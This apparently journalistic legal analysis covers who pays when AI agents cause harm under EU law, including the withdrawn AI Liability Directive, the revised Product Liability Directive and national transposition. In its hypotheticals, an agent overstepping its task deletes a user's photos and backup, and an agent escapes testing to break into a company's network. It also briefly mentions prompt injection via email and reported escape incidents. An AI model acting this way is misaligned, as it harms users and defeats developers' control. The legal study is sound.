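If the Commission fined a laboratory over an agent's attack, the victim would receive none of the money. The AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation. Victims have to rely on other laws, mainly product liability law and national negligence rules.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Act and make such claims easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

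### What the withdrawn proposal would have changed

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The second part is especially hard with AI, because the victim would have to show how a mistake in building or running a system led to a particular output. The proposal would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to prove a case in two ways:

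- A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.
- Once the victim had proved a relevant fault, the court could have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The victim still had to show that this was reasonably likely and that the output caused the damage.

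Suppose an agent wipes a firm's records, and the firm proves that the agent's maker skipped a security test required by law. Under ordinary negligence rules, the firm must also prove that skipping the test caused the loss. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that it did, and the maker would have had to prove otherwise. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

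The proposal would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates. The law that the EU did adopt covers only individuals and only some kinds of loss.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. The new directive lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

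The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date, which is one day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but an agent may soon come under the new rules because the law treats it as a new product once an update or its own learning changes it substantially. For example, an agent first sold in October 2026 could come under the new rules in 2027 if its maker gave it the power to make payments and this created a risk the maker had not originally assessed.

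When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a firm that stores and ships the product can be liable. A distributor can be liable if the victim asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace or a trader it controls was the seller.

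This chain suits physical goods better than agents. If a company in Seattle sells subscriptions through its own website, there is no importer, warehouse or shop. An app store might count as a marketplace, but it could avoid liability by making clear who the seller is.

The directive also limits compensation claims to natural persons, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over that person's claim.

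| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that a doctor has certified | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes |
| Deleted work files | No |
| Money sent to the wrong account | No |
| Leaked private emails | No, but data-protection law may |
| A job lost because an agent ranked applicants unfairly | No, but discrimination law may |
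| A company's lost business | No |

Agents mostly send messages, move money and change files at work, so much of the damage they are likely to do falls outside the directive.

### Free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the Munich company builds such software into its hiring tool, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for any defect in it.

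A laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights would find it harder to use this exemption. The preamble describes open-source software as software with openly shared source code, and publishing only weights may not meet that description. The release might also count as commercial, as it might under the AI Act. A victim who won on both points would still have to collect compensation from a company in China, so it would be easier to pursue a European firm that had built the model into its product.

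### How many countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. At least five had adopted theirs by the end of October. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, adopted its law two days later, according to its announcement *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces*.

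Many others will be late. Sweden's bill would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed France and Spain among the countries reporting no significant progress. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The responsible ministry still said it would meet the deadline.

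The delay matters because a person cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company until the member state has put it into national law. Until then, victims have to use the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Victims could also sue the state for losses its delay caused.

### A foreign agent deletes a teacher's files

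Suppose the teacher in Lisbon subscribes to the Seattle company's personal agent in 2027 and asks it to free up space on her laptop. The agent deletes ten years of family photographs and then their backup. A specialist recovers most of the photographs for €400.

The teacher can claim because she is a natural person and the photographs are private. She could not claim for her lesson plans, because the directive excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately. She could claim the €400. Under the 1985 law, which excludes the first €500 of property damage, she would have received nothing even if a court had accepted that photographs are property. Portuguese law determines whether she can also claim for the distress of losing the rest.

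Her main claim is against the Seattle company, as the agent's manufacturer. She could also sue the San Francisco laboratory that supplies the model, because the directive covers makers of defective components. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either. The laboratory has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for instance because the Seattle company let the agent delete files without asking.

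The teacher must prove her loss, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The preamble is helpful on agents because it states that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm. The company could argue that the agent did what she asked, but the test includes reasonably foreseeable use, and it is highly foreseeable that users will give agents vague instructions.

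She does not have to explain how the model works. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If the logs are too complex to settle the matter, she may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Reed Smith notes that draft laws in Finland and Sweden make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive.

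The Seattle company cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes the teacher. It would owe just as much if an attacker had caused the deletion by hiding an instruction in an email, provided a defect in the agent let the attack succeed. A court could reduce the award if she was careless herself, for example by approving a list of files without reading it. The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That would be hard to prove for an agent that deletes the wrong files, because this kind of failure is well known. Finland does not allow this defence.

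The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. In Reed Smith's survey, Portugal was one of five countries with no known progress on a national law, so the teacher might have to sue under the old rules. Few people would take a company in Seattle to court over €400 in any case. If the same fault affected 10,000 subscribers, their losses would come to:

10,000 × €400 = €4 million

A consumer organisation could bring that claim for all of them under the EU's law on representative actions.

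The teacher might also be able to sue the San Francisco laboratory's EU representative. The AI Act requires the laboratory to have one, but not the Seattle company, and the Product Liability Directive makes the representative of a foreign component maker liable for defects in the component. The Commission cannot fine the representative under the AI Act. No court has yet considered whether lawmakers meant the directive's rule to include representatives for AI models. Firms that offer this service may want to insure themselves against such claims before a court decides.

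### An escaped agent breaks into a company

Suppose an agent escapes during testing at the San Francisco laboratory and enters the network of a logistics company in Hamburg. The company spends €200,000 on repairs and loses €500,000 of business while its warehouses stand idle.

The company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can and the directive does not cover data used professionally. A driver injured when the agent disabled a crane could claim for the injury, but the laboratory would not be liable if it proved that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service in the EU. Unreleased models may therefore fall outside the directive, as they may fall outside the AI Act, but under the directive the manufacturer has to prove that the exemption applies.

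The company would have to sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves untouched. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, here Germany. The company must show that the laboratory negligently damaged its property or another protected right, and that this caused the loss. German courts have sometimes treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stores it, which would help the company recover its repair costs. But German negligence law does not generally compensate purely financial loss, so the company could recover the €500,000 only if it resulted from damage to a protected right. French law has no such general limit, so the laboratory could owe much more if the same attack caused the damage in France.

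To prove negligence, the company would compare the laboratory's conduct with what a careful developer would have done. It could cite the Code of Practice, which calls for isolated test environments, and the laboratory's own published safety framework. After the incidents of summer 2026, any developer would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. A Commission decision that the laboratory had breached the AI Act would also be useful evidence.

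Getting the laboratory's records is harder. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's new law goes further than the directive by letting courts order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. But those powers are for product liability claims, so the Hamburg company could not rely on them in a negligence case. It could instead ask a federal court in California to order the laboratory to hand over evidence, which American law allows for lawsuits abroad. The company would first have to know whose agent had attacked it, and some victims of the summer's incidents had not even noticed the attacks.

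If the company won in Germany, its award would be easier to enforce than a Commission fine. California's law on foreign money judgments covers compensation, so a Californian court could enforce the award if it accepted that the German court had jurisdiction and had given the laboratory a fair hearing. The company could also sue in California from the start.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given this company only limited help. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and an agent on a hacking test would probably not be one. A court might have presumed the causal link, but the company would still have had to prove that the laboratory was at fault, which is the harder part in a case like this.

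### Whether an escape is a crime

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally breaks into a computer system without permission. It covers attacks on computers in the EU even if the attacker is elsewhere. If an operator in Texas told an agent to break into the Hamburg company's network, German prosecutors could charge the operator as they would any other hacker.

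An escape is different because nobody at the laboratory wanted the agent to attack anyone. An agent cannot commit a crime, and the directive's preamble excludes acts without criminal intent. The directive also makes a company liable when poor supervision allows someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit, but this rule assumes that a person, not an agent, committed the offence.

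Prosecutors might have a case in countries such as Germany, where intent can include knowingly accepting that a crime may result. If the laboratory's managers knew that earlier agents had broken out, fixed nothing and ran the same test again, a prosecutor could argue that they had accepted the risk of another attack. The managers would reply that they had trusted the agent not to break out, which would make them negligent at worst. A conviction would mainly punish the people responsible, though German and French courts can also award compensation to victims as part of a criminal case.

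### Whether Europe needs new liability rules

The members of the European Parliament who wrote to the Commission want rules that make it easier to hold AI providers to account. Pandit, the Dublin researcher, told AFP that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold it, The New Indian Express reported. The law firm Steptoe also warns that responsibility may be hard to divide among the model's developer, the agent's provider, the deployer and the user.

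The Product Liability Directive solves part of this problem for consumers, who can sue several companies without working out each one's share of the blame, but businesses have no equivalent. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for operators of high-risk AI to be liable without fault and to carry compulsory insurance, with compensation limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. This was stronger than the proposal that the Commission later withdrew.

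The Commission said it withdrew its proposal because of political deadlock. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later added that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state would have implemented it differently. The uneven progress on the Product Liability Directive supports her point, but it is also an argument for a regulation, which would apply directly in every country.

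Technology companies argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules were enough, and that more rules would add cost and uncertainty before anyone knew how these worked. German business had similar complaints about the product rules themselves. At a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry said that the government's bill went further than EU law required and did too little to protect trade secrets. He warned that this could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business.

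At the same hearing, Felix Methmann of the German consumer federation said the bill did not go far enough. He wanted victims to have a right to information before going to court and, if experience showed it was needed, a compensation fund that did not use public money. The final law gave each side something by extending disclosure to third parties and adding an expert procedure to protect trade secrets.

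The industry argument is reasonable for cases like the teacher's, where the new rules are generous and nobody has yet tried them. It is much weaker for the Hamburg company, which those rules exclude. Bringing back the 2022 proposal would not help the company much either, since it would still have to prove fault. A more useful rule would make a developer liable for damage by an agent that escapes from its tests, whether or not anyone was careless. The developer chooses to run the test and is the only party that can contain the agent, while the victim has no part in it. The main objection is that one escape could cause losses too large to insure, and a limit on liability like the one Parliament suggested in 2020 would partly answer it.

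No such proposal is under discussion in Brussels. The Commission's first review of the Product Liability Directive is not due until December 2030. The directive already allows member states to set up funds for victims who cannot find anyone to hold liable, but those funds are only for people harmed by defective products. A company attacked by an escaped agent would probably have to rely on its own insurance.
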